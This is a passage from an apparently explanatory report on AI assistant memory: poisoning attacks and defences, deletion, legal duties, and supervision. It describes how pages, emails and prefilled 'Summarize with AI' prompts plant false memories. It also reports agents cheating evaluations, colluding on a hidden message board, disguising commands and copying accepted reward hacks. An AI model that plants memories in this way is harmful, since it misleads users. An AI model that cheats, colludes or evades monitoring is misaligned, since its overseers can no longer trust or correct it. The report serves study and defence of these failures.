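| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69% |

Sonnet saved fewer false memories than GPT-5.4 but used the ones it saved much more often, so it did worse overall. But on agent actions, the combined rate of saving and using false memories was 3% for Sonnet and 60 to 66% for the other four models.

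When the later request had nothing to do with the false memory, the combined rate was at most 1% for conversations and 5% for agent tasks. But these low rates depended on a model choosing which memories were relevant. With similarity search, which always returns the closest entries however poor the match, the estimated rate for agent tasks rose as high as 27.5%.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the real ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They had picked these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result is a poor guide to how often a new attempt would work, but it does show that the problem wasn't limited to the laboratory set-up. Both companies have since changed their memory systems, and these tests don't cover the new ones.

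### Over many sessions

Poisoning a memory store is less effective when it already holds hundreds of ordinary memories. Yang and colleagues placed a false instruction in one tool result, such as an email the agent had opened, and tracked its effects over dozens of later tasks in five memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the instruction affected at least one later task in 15 to 46% of runs. After they improved the wording for each system, the share rose to 30 to 71%.

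They then filled each store with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack. The false instruction affected at most about 5% of later tasks. It affected none in Letta, which had been among the most vulnerable systems when its store started empty. But with Memora, another of the five, 45% of runs still had at least one affected task, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to misdirect a single payment.

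The false memory could also multiply. If an agent acts on it and then saves a record of what it did, the store contains a second version, which looks like evidence of how the user works. In A-MEM, a system of linked notes, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the improved attack retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original entry may not be enough to remove the false memory.

### Outside the laboratory

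In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that web pages and documents could make ChatGPT save false memories. One such memory made the ChatGPT Mac app send copies of later conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked that method of sending data in September 2024, but outside text could still create memories. Dash and colleagues also cite 2025 reports of memory poisoning in Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

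The best evidence of people trying this for gain comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, some in health and finance, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons are available online.

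Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many users ended up with a planted memory. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. The method is still hard to defend against because the attacker's words arrive in the user's own message, so a rule that only the user may create memories wouldn't stop it.

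### Before the write

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a simple one, which told models not to save anything from outside content unless the user confirmed it. They also tried a longer one that software had revised after each failure, and the simple instruction combined with markers around the untrusted document. Then they adapted the attack to each defence. The table gives the percentage of false personal details that models saved.

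| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Revised instruction | Revised instruction, adapted attack | Simple instruction and markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 64.6 | 3.0 |
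| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 56.4 |

The revised instruction seemed to nearly solve the problem, but once the attack was adapted to it, Kimi again saved about two-thirds of the false details. Markers worked well for Kimi but not for DeepSeek. A developer would therefore have to test the defence on the exact model in use and retest it after switching models.

Neither instruction harmed normal use much. Models saved a memory after all but one of 840 direct requests to remember something, and what they saved matched the request 95% of the time. These requests came without documents, though, so the test doesn't show whether a cautious assistant would miss useful facts in a real invoice.

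The simple instruction already told models to wait for the user's confirmation, but GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the false details. Software that holds back a memory until the user clicks "Save" would be much stronger, because the model couldn't skip the step, but none of these studies measured it. Users should catch an invented preference, since they know what they like, but people who see such requests all day may approve them without reading. A process that writes memories overnight would also have to hold its requests until the user is available.

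Another option is to scan documents before the assistant reads them. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the best scanner, a small open model called Gemma-4-26B, flagged almost every poisoned document and no clean ones. In over 95% of cases, it also located the added passage precisely enough for software to remove it and keep the rest.

But these passages contained instructions, which a scanner can look for. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent agents emails and calendar invitations with false information, such as a claim that a colleague's address had changed. The agents saved 98% of it, and it changed their later behavior about 60% of the time. One existing detector caught none of the messages. GPT-5.4 mini, asked to look for prompt injection, caught 85% of those worded as commands but only 6% of those worded politely.

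### Where the memory came from

If wording isn't a reliable sign, the source may be a better one. Torres and colleagues built a defence, AM-Sentry, that rates each candidate memory before it enters the store. In its middle setting, a model gives the memory a score o for its origin, from 1.0 for the user to 0.2 for an untrusted email, and a score t for its type, from 1.0 for an instruction to 0 for a plain fact. The risk is

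V = t × (1 − o)

and the software rejects anything with a risk of 0.6 or more. An instruction from an untrusted email scores 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so it stays out. A new email address counts as contact information, with t = 0.1, and scores only 0.08. The formula therefore sees almost no risk in the changed-address attack, even though a wrong address can send confidential files to a stranger. A separate score for usefulness could still reject the memory, but an address the agent will need tends to look useful. This may be one reason why at least 70% of the false memories still got in when GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash did the rating.

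The strictest setting also checks what a memory could do, such as redirect messages or leak information, and can reject it for that reason alone. With three of the four models, it let in an average of 15% of the false memories, but it let in 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which was evidently too weak for the task.

Ratings by source work only if the store reliably tracks where each memory came from, and Dash and colleagues found no robust way of doing this in current systems. The software would have to record the source when it writes the memory, and keep that record when background consolidation merges entries. Even then, a message from a colleague's hacked account would carry a trusted label, and a "Summarize with AI" link would look like the user's own request.

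*MemPoison* (2026) found that the defences available at the time were much weaker against less direct attacks. Defence is difficult because, as Yang and colleagues describe, some entries are harmless on their own and do damage only when the agent retrieves them together or when a particular situation arises later. A firmer measure is to give an agent a read-only memory store whenever it handles outside text, as Anthropic's Managed Agents allow. The agent then can't save an attacker's claim in that store, but it also can't save anything useful from the session there.

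### At retrieval, and before acting

AM-Sentry's second part checks memories again when the agent retrieves them. It drops entries that don't bear on the current request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions from an untrusted source. Together with the strictest rules for writing memories, it brought the overall attack success rate below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama. Answer quality fell only slightly. In the agent that Torres and colleagues examined most closely, a score for how well answers matched the reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 in the affected configurations. The checks require extra model calls, which take time and cost money.

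Torres and colleagues didn't test the defence against attackers who knew about it. Given what happened to Kimi once the attack adapted, the real protection is probably weaker than these figures suggest.

The last chance to catch a false memory is just before the agent does something hard to undo. If the assistant shows the owner the recipient's address before sending the invoice, a wrong address may stand out however it got into the store. None of these studies measured this either. The software has to enforce the check, since in some of their attacks Torres and colleagues tried to make agents send emails without the user's review. The check can't help with a planted recommendation, because a user who asks for the best accounting software gets a plausible answer and has no action to refuse.

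## Who can see, correct and delete what is remembered?

Users who suspect an assistant has stored something false or embarrassing first have to find it, which is easiest in Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude's settings list everything it remembers, grouped by topic, and users can open, edit or delete any topic. They can also tell Claude in a chat to change or forget something, and the change applies from the next conversation.

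The list covers only what Claude has saved to memory. On paid plans Claude can also search old chats, including those from which it saved nothing, so a user who wants to remove a remark has to check both places.

ChatGPT's memory summary is incomplete by design. OpenAI calls it a high-level view and says a detail may be missing because it is less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or from a source that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable, and sensitive details could well be among those left out. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that these omissions make the record harder to audit.

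OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail on a subject. This may bring up something the summary omits, but the user has to know what to ask about, and the generated answer may also leave things out. ChatGPT can also list sources below a reply, such as the past chat or email it drew on. This list is probably the best tool for tracing an odd answer, although OpenAI warns that it may not include every factor. Because both methods can miss things, a user can't be sure that ChatGPT doesn't remember a particular fact.

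Gemini's summary is editable and has a history of changes, but officially only paying users in the United States get it.

### From a chat to a summary to the next summary

Once the user has found the memory, deleting it may not be enough. Suppose the owner of the invoicing firm complains to ChatGPT that Hoekstra, the client from the earlier example, pays late. That night a background process adds "Hoekstra pays late" to the memory. A month later, it merges this with a remark about another client and writes "Some clients pay late, so suggest deposits." The owner then deletes the original chat. The advice about deposits can remain, with nothing in it to show that it came partly from the deleted chat.

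In the notation used for dreaming, D is the background process, M the memory and H the chat history. If the owner deletes a chat c after the first run, the two runs are

M₁ = D(M₀, H)

M₂ = D(M₁, H without c)

The second run can't read the deleted chat, c, but it can read the earlier summary, M₁, which contains information from c. Information from a deleted chat can therefore pass from one summary to the next indefinitely. A company could prevent this by rebuilding the memory from the remaining chats after every deletion, but this takes a lot of computation for someone with years of history. It could also record which chats each sentence in the memory came from, but would have to keep that record accurate through every merge.

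The opposite mistake is to delete the entry but keep the chat, because D can still read c and may write the same entry again on its next run. OpenAI's advice is consistent with both problems. The company tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to remove the information from the summary, other chats, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps.

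| What the user does | What can remain |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: selects "Don't mention this again" | The memory's source, such as a chat, file or email |
| ChatGPT: deletes a chat | A saved memory made from it |
| ChatGPT: deletes a saved memory | Mentions in past chats; a log of the memory for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: deletes the summary and turns memory off | Past chats, which ChatGPT may draw on if the user turns memory on again |
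| ChatGPT: disconnects an app | Past chats that already used its contents |
| Claude: deletes a chat | Topics that Claude saved from it |
| Claude: deletes a topic | The chat it came from |

Deleting a chat removed its contents from Claude's earlier daily summary within 24 hours. Users who learned this may not realize that they now have to delete the topics separately.

An advantage of the present design is that a deleted topic should stay deleted unless the subject comes up again, since no background process seems to reread old chats. Users can also reset Claude's memory, which permanently deletes everything in it, including project memories. They can instead pause memory, which keeps the entries but stops Claude from using or adding to them.

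Deleting information from a memory store also doesn't remove it from a model's weights. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. The experiments with invented facts showed that traces of training text can remain in a model that no longer answers questions about it.

### What an employer can see

When an employee uses Claude through an employer's Team or Enterprise plan, the account's owners decide whether memory is available. They can't turn it on for a particular member, or view or edit a member's memories.

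An owner can't open a colleague's memory in Claude, but this protects employees less than it seems to. Exports of the organization's conversation history include memory entries, so the owner can presumably read them there. Exports also include incognito chats, which Anthropic keeps for at least 30 days even though they never enter memory or the member's own chat history.

At the end of August 2026, according to Anthropic, every member's memories were deleted immediately when an owner turned memory off. By late November, the entries stayed in storage, and Claude could use them again if an owner turned memory back on. This change prevents an owner from deleting a whole company's memories by turning the feature off by mistake. But while memory is off, members can't view or delete their entries in settings, although exports still include them, so it is safer for employees to delete unwanted entries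 before then.

Some organizations set a retention period, after which Claude deletes chats. Where Anthropic's new unified version of Claude is on, the same period applies to memory, counted from an entry's last update. With a 90-day period, an entry last updated on 1 March would be due for deletion around 30 May. If Claude adds to that entry in April, the entry can last longer, although Anthropic says that parts of an entry may be removed while the rest stays. Project memory is exempt and lasts as long as the project.

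Logging has a larger gap, because on Enterprise plans Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to memory. It does log when an owner turns memory on or off, and it logs access to memory entries as it does for conversations. Suppose an employee changes the signature limit in Claude's memory from 5,000 to 50,000 euros, and an invoice for 20,000 then goes out with one signature. The log wouldn't show who changed the limit or when. The firm could compare exports from before and after the change, but only if someone had made the earlier one.

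ChatGPT workspace administrators can also manage memory settings and decide which roles may use them. OpenAI doesn't say on its memory page whether administrators can read members' memories or whether it logs edits.

### A record of every change

Developers who use Claude Managed Agents get much better records. Every change to a memory creates a new version, which nobody can alter except by redacting it. According to *Memory Versions*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, each version records the time, the kind of change, and who or what made it: an agent in a particular session, a human user, an API key (the credential a program uses to identify itself) or a service account.

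If an agent had raised the signature limit, the developer could look up the session that made the change. The version identifies only the session, so the developer would have to read the transcript to learn whether the new limit came from the owner or from a supplier's email. Each session's event log also records reads, so the developer could search for other sessions that opened the same file and may have acted on the wrong limit.

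Anthropic provides no single command for rolling back a memory, so the developer has to retrieve the old version and write its text into the memory again. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, but keeps the most recent versions longer if the memory is still in use. A company that discovers a problem after three months may have lost the version it needs, unless it has been exporting the history. Letta's agents can keep a similar history in Git.

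Keeping a complete history makes erasure harder. When a developer deletes a memory, the text of its earlier versions stays in the store. To remove that text, the developer has to redact each version. Redaction blanks the content, file name, size and hash (a code computed from the text) but keeps the record of who made the change and when. Blanking the hash is a sensible precaution, because anyone who has it can test guesses about a short text. The developer can't redact the current version without first replacing or deleting it.

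Even then, the information may still exist elsewhere. Session transcripts remain until the developer deletes them, and a dream produces a second store that may contain the same facts. Anthropic recommends redaction for fulfilling users' deletion requests, but redacting only the original store may not be enough to fulfill them.

These tools are for developers. Someone who talks to a company's agent can inspect or correct its memory only if the company has built a way to do so.

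### Six questions about a stored item

Ding and colleagues argue in their June 2026 survey that researchers have paid too little attention to all this. The survey's subject is broader than memory. It covers anything an agent keeps that can affect its later behavior, including permissions, credentials and unfinished tasks. Ding and colleagues propose six properties to check for each stored item. Applied to the signature rule, they look like this:

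| Property | Question | Answer for the signature rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits it to influence an action? | The owner decides who has to sign |
| Scope | Which users, tasks and times does it apply to? | The firm's own invoices, until the owner changes the rule |
| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace or lock it? | The owner can change the limit |
| Provenance | What source, time and process did it come from? | The owner's message of 12 March |
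| Recoverability | Can someone undo what the agent did because of it? | Only with a list of the invoices it affected |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | A policy |

The saved sentence, "Invoices over 5,000 euros need a second signature", contains almost none of this. Managed Agents' version history covers much of provenance and mutability, and the event log helps with recoverability. Neither shows that the person who stated the rule had the authority to set it.

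Ding and colleagues classified 435 works, most of them recent research on agents, by the stages of a memory's life they deal with. A work can count towards several stages. They found 269 works (about 62%) that deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 88 with auditing, 66 with forgetting and 27 (about 6%) with rollback. None of the works reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds, or what resources it takes.

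Most of the researchers' later searches specifically targeted governance subjects such as deletion and rollback, so they didn't simply overlook this work, and an unbiased sample might include even less of it. A second person, who couldn't see the original labels, classified 236 of the works and mostly agreed (0.82 for the stages and 0.74 for the six properties, where 1 would be complete agreement). The survey doesn't cover every work, and products can be ahead of the literature, as Managed Agents' rollback shows. The share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though rollback alone stayed under 10%.

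The figure of 27 also combines three tasks of very different difficulty. Restoring an old note is easy. Reversing a half-finished job is harder. Some effects outside the software, such as a payment or a sent email, may be impossible to undo.

Existing approaches to forgetting can leave information in the system. Many systems rank old or rarely used memories lower in searches. This keeps clutter out of the context window, but the memories are still in the store, and the right question can bring them back. In *Memory Sandbox*, an experimental interface, users could delete a memory they saw on the screen, but not the summaries a model had already made from it.

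Ding and colleagues' pilot evaluation, AOEP-v0, tests for such failures. It follows a series of events and examines snapshots of what the system has stored, rather than grading its answers, so that fixed rules can determine whether it made the changes it should have. After a deletion request, for example, a system that answers "I don't know" would still fail if a copy of the deleted information survived in a summary. The pilot illustrated that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information needed for these checks. This limits what outsiders can inspect, but it doesn't show how often deletion fails in commercial assistants.

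### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the very similar UK GDPR give people rights over their personal data, whatever controls a company offers. People can obtain a copy of the data an organization holds about them, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. The organization normally has a month to respond. These rights cover an assistant's memory as well as a customer database, so a European ChatGPT user can ask OpenAI for remembered details that the summary page leaves out.

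The rights belong to the person the data is about, who may never have used the assistant. If Hoekstra is a sole trader, Hoekstra can ask the invoicing firm to erase the remark about late payment. Suppose the firm's employees use Claude. The owner can search an export for Hoekstra's name but can't edit the employees' memories, so each employee would have to delete the relevant entries. If the owner has switched memory off, the employees can't delete entries in settings either.

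The right to erasure has exceptions. The firm can keep the invoices if tax law requires it, but it would need a different reason to keep an assistant's note about Hoekstra's habits.

Regulators have only recently begun to discuss what this means for AI agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) promised in June 2025 to study them and published its report on 8 January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026). *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's report, describes a concern raised by people the ICO consulted that a false detail in an agent's memory is likely to affect many decisions, whether the agent picked it up or made it up. Fixing the problem might only involve resetting some preferences, or it might require changes to the model.

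The ICO also states that organizations shouldn't give an agent access to personal information just because it might be useful in the future. This is hard to reconcile with persistent memory, which requires guessing what will be useful later. An organization can easily justify letting an invoicing agent store a client's VAT number, but a general instruction to save anything interesting about clients would be harder to justify. The ICO hasn't specified exactly what is allowed, and plans to set out its expectations in a code of practice.

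Spain's regulator, the AEPD, covers memory in more detail in its February 2026 guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which lists measures such as dividing memory into separate compartments, setting strict retention periods and disabling storage. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD wants clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long, for both memory and technical logs. NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance* adds that organizations should be able to search an agent's memory and erase things from it. That would be a good minimum standard for any company with a memory store. The guide is for organizations and doesn't cover people's private use of agents.

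Erasing personal data is difficult even without AI. In 2025, European data protection authorities jointly examined how organizations handle erasure. Their joint board, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), reported in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that organizations had trouble deciding how long to keep data and deleting it from backups. The exercise wasn't about AI memory, but an organization that can't reliably delete a customer's record from a backup will probably find it even harder to remove that customer from a summary that a model has rewritten several times.

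*Memory as cookies* considers whether the EU's rules for cookies should apply to AI memory files stored on a user's own computer, such as Claude Code's notes. Those rules generally require consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested.

### When a court forbids deletion

A court can override a user's choice to delete. *The New York Times* and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to keep ChatGPT's output as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws provide for it. By May, it still hadn't told her whether it would keep these chats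 without a court order.

On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. A few days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

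OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed that October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It could therefore still have a copy of a chat that a user in Ohio deleted in June 2025, but it no longer had to keep one that a user in Germany deleted that month. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving new logs from accounts associated with about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the requests came from.

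In March 2026, Wang told OpenAI in the same case to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The preservation order covered ChatGPT's output and didn't mention memory. But lawyers in other cases may well ask for memory summaries, which condense months of conversations into a few minutes' reading.

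## What does persistent memory change for people who supervise AI agents?

Companies usually test how a model behaves with an empty memory before releasing it. Six months later, the deployed agent is that model plus everything it has written to memory since. In the notation used earlier, the tests examine G(U, ∅), the model's response to an input U when its memory is empty, while customers get G(U, R(U, M)), its response when it also receives whatever R retrieves from the store M.

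When an agent has persistent memory, old text can influence a new task, so a supervisor has to consider what the agent stored weeks or months before, as well as the current prompt and tool permissions. Ding and colleagues describe the more convenient reasoning this undermines, which is that if an agent forgets everything between tasks, a supervisor can judge each task separately and expect the agent to behave well as long as the prompt is clean and the agent has permission for the tools it uses.

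### What the companies test

A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some tests of agents with existing histories. They appear in an appendix that OpenAI added in late September about dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and handle recurring work across ChatGPT, text messages, email and Slack.

One test gave dots an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same persistent environment. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks, and it had to infer them from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the runs with five related tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. It found no severe violations, only moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

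Some of this increase would happen even if the agent's behavior stayed the same, because a longer run has more opportunities for a mistake. Suppose that OpenAI counted violations anywhere in a run, and that each task carried the same independent chance of one. A rate of 8.6% over seven tasks then means a chance of about 1.28% per task, and twelve tasks would give

1 − (1 − 0.0128)¹² ≈ 0.143

So length alone would explain a rise to about 14%. The rest of the rise may be due to chance, or dots may have become worse at keeping tasks separate as the number of tasks grew.

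OpenAI also gave the model simulated deadlines of up to a year, and its behavior didn't get clearly worse with longer ones. It tried to get around a warning in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute deadline and 15.0% with a one-year deadline, though OpenAI cautions that the lower figure may just reflect less effort. The model hadn't worked for a year, so these tests are weak evidence about the effects of accumulated memory.

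Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is over 200 pages long, lists tests of harmful requests, prompt injection, honesty and much else in its table of contents. It lists no safety test of a model with months of accumulated memory, although one could be part of a larger evaluation. Anthropic also monitors how its own staff's agents behave, which could catch some problems that begin in memory. The company knows how to test models with memory, because it has measured the benefits. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that a folder of notes improved the model's play in the game *Slay the Spire* three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's.

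The companies' safety frameworks also focus mostly on models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to evaluating its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk. When OpenAI applied its own framework to dots, it gave them the same ratings as Astra: High for biology and chemistry, and Critical for cybersecurity. Using the same ratings makes more sense for capabilities than for behavior, since a few months of office notes probably won't add much to an agent's knowledge of virology. OpenAI did review the safeguards for dots separately.

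Developers who want to start testing with memory can use *PersistBench*, a test by Pulipaka and colleagues of whether memories intrude on answers. It is available in Inspect Evals, the UK government's public collection of AI tests. But it uses at most 16 short memories per question, far fewer than an agent accumulates in months of work.

### Behavior that drifts as memory grows

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B practise on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. When they then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its context window. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests.

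The cause isn't certain, but Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which the memory showed earlier actions and how they had been rated. Seven leading models then handled a new request. None acted unsafely without the memory, but with it they did so in 71.8% of cases on average, usually by repeating whatever had earned good ratings. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers designed these memories to mislead, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in a real clinic.

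A third experiment ran a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent's behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a supervisor watching for a slow decline would have had no warning. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

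It's hard to measure drift in a real deployment because the work changes along with the memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 1,867 emails from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. An email agent with memory committed more and more violations as it worked through the emails. So did an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

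To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They paused the agent after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 questions to a read-only copy of its memory and to the same model without any. For each length of history n, they calculated

q(n) = questions that fail because of memory / all questions

A question counted only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from the memory.

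In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, q mostly rose as the history grew. It reached about 0.3 to 0.5 in memory systems that searched the whole history broadly, but mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 in a system that kept only recent text. These rates are inflated because the researchers picked questions that had already caused trouble in a trial run. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The trend remained when the order of the interactions was shuffled, so it depended more on what the agent had stored than on when it had stored it.

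No attacker was involved, and most of the stored text was harmless. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant at a medical practice keeps notes on one diabetic patient's treatment and her family's heart problems. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant includes the first patient's notes in its reply because they look relevant.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two agent programs with access to the user's files and passwords. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had a workflow note it had written itself, and following the note carelessly would expose a password. The researchers then surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer notes. With more of this filler, agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and program, and none ever pointed out the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest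 increase, while GPT-5.4 reached two of the 20 tasks in OpenClaw and six in SecLaw.

That is a small number of tasks, but 20,000 tokens is also a small memory, about a fiftieth of a current context window.

In *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), however, ordinary accumulated memories slightly improved safety, to about 1.14 times the starting level. Whether drift occurs probably depends on what the agent stores and how widely it searches, so a supervisor can't assume either result for a particular agent without testing it.

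### When agents read one another's text

When agents share a memory store instead of each having their own, they can also pick up one another's habits, and sometimes they share text that nobody intended as a memory.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the evaluation group METR, they sent over 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Many were looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later agents could read what earlier ones had left, and together they reached milestones that none could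 have reached alone.

It's less clear how much the messages changed the agents' goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat.

An experiment can answer that question better, because the researcher decides what each agent sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer, and the instructions forbade this. Some agents could open a shared file containing their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected.

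| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Shared record with only honest work | 4% |
| Shared record with a cheat labelled accepted | 94% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an empty record | 32% |
| New problem, with notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |
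| New problem, with notes from an agent that had seen an empty record | 32% |

These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The message-board incident shows that supervisors need to check whether agents are really isolated, since any place where one agent can write and another can read may work as shared memory. Vaid's experiment shows that a few lines in a shared record can make a model break a rule it mostly follows when working alone. Neither tested a commercial memory feature. The message board was an accident that lasted a few days, and Vaid's shared file was part of the experiment.

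The last two rows of the table are closest to persistent memory, and they're fairly reassuring. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, most of the effect disappeared. The notes may have left out the cheat, so a store that keeps full examples of past work could behave more like the shared record. Vaid says nobody yet knows whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory has lasting effects.

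An AI reviewer correctly rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. An entry labeled "rejected" is still a working example that other agents can copy. For people who clean up a shared store, moving the entry out of the agents' reach and keeping a copy for investigators seems safer, although Vaid didn't test removal.

### Reviewing many sessions at once

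People who oversee agents often read a sample of sessions and look for mistakes, but this can miss drift. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), drift can build up over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any single step.

A generous refund, for example, looks like good service until somebody notices that the agent has granted every request since June. Even then, the sessions with refunds may not show why, because the agent may have written the note that led to them in a different session. If the agent has had 1,000 sessions and a reviewer reads 20 at random, there is a 2% chance that the sample includes that session.

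Finding such patterns requires linking sessions, which reduces users' privacy. The company must keep conversations for longer and let a person or another model compare them, including conversations that users thought were separate. The record may have gaps if users delete some of them. OpenAI already uses what it calls safety context, which combines safety signals from several conversations. Comparing short signals could expose less than rereading everything, but it works only for problems that somebody thought to look for in advance.

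Linking sessions also takes a lot of work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went towards experiments. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. A company with a customer service agent has a much easier job, but few companies would pay even $3 to examine each session.

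### Can't people just read the memory?

Supervisors can read, compare, restore and erase notes more easily than changes to a model's weights. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, removing a coding agent's saved strategies returned it to a 99.4% refusal rate, because its weights had never changed. They also found that models that trained their own weights gradually became less safe, and extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. A developer who has kept the old weights can restore them, but loses everything the model has learned since, whereas a developer working with notes can delete one line and keep the rest.

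A useful memory can also be short enough to read. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (Pedada, Dhavala and Patil, 2026) describes a system in use at Apple that keeps only task instructions, descriptions of the data, tool settings and output requirements. In one test, the agent had to reproduce a format that users had specified in an earlier session. It succeeded in all 12 trials with this short memory, in 8 of 12 with the full conversation history, and in none without memory. The full history used about twice as many tokens as the short memory. The short memory was at least no worse, though the difference between 12 and 8 could be chance.

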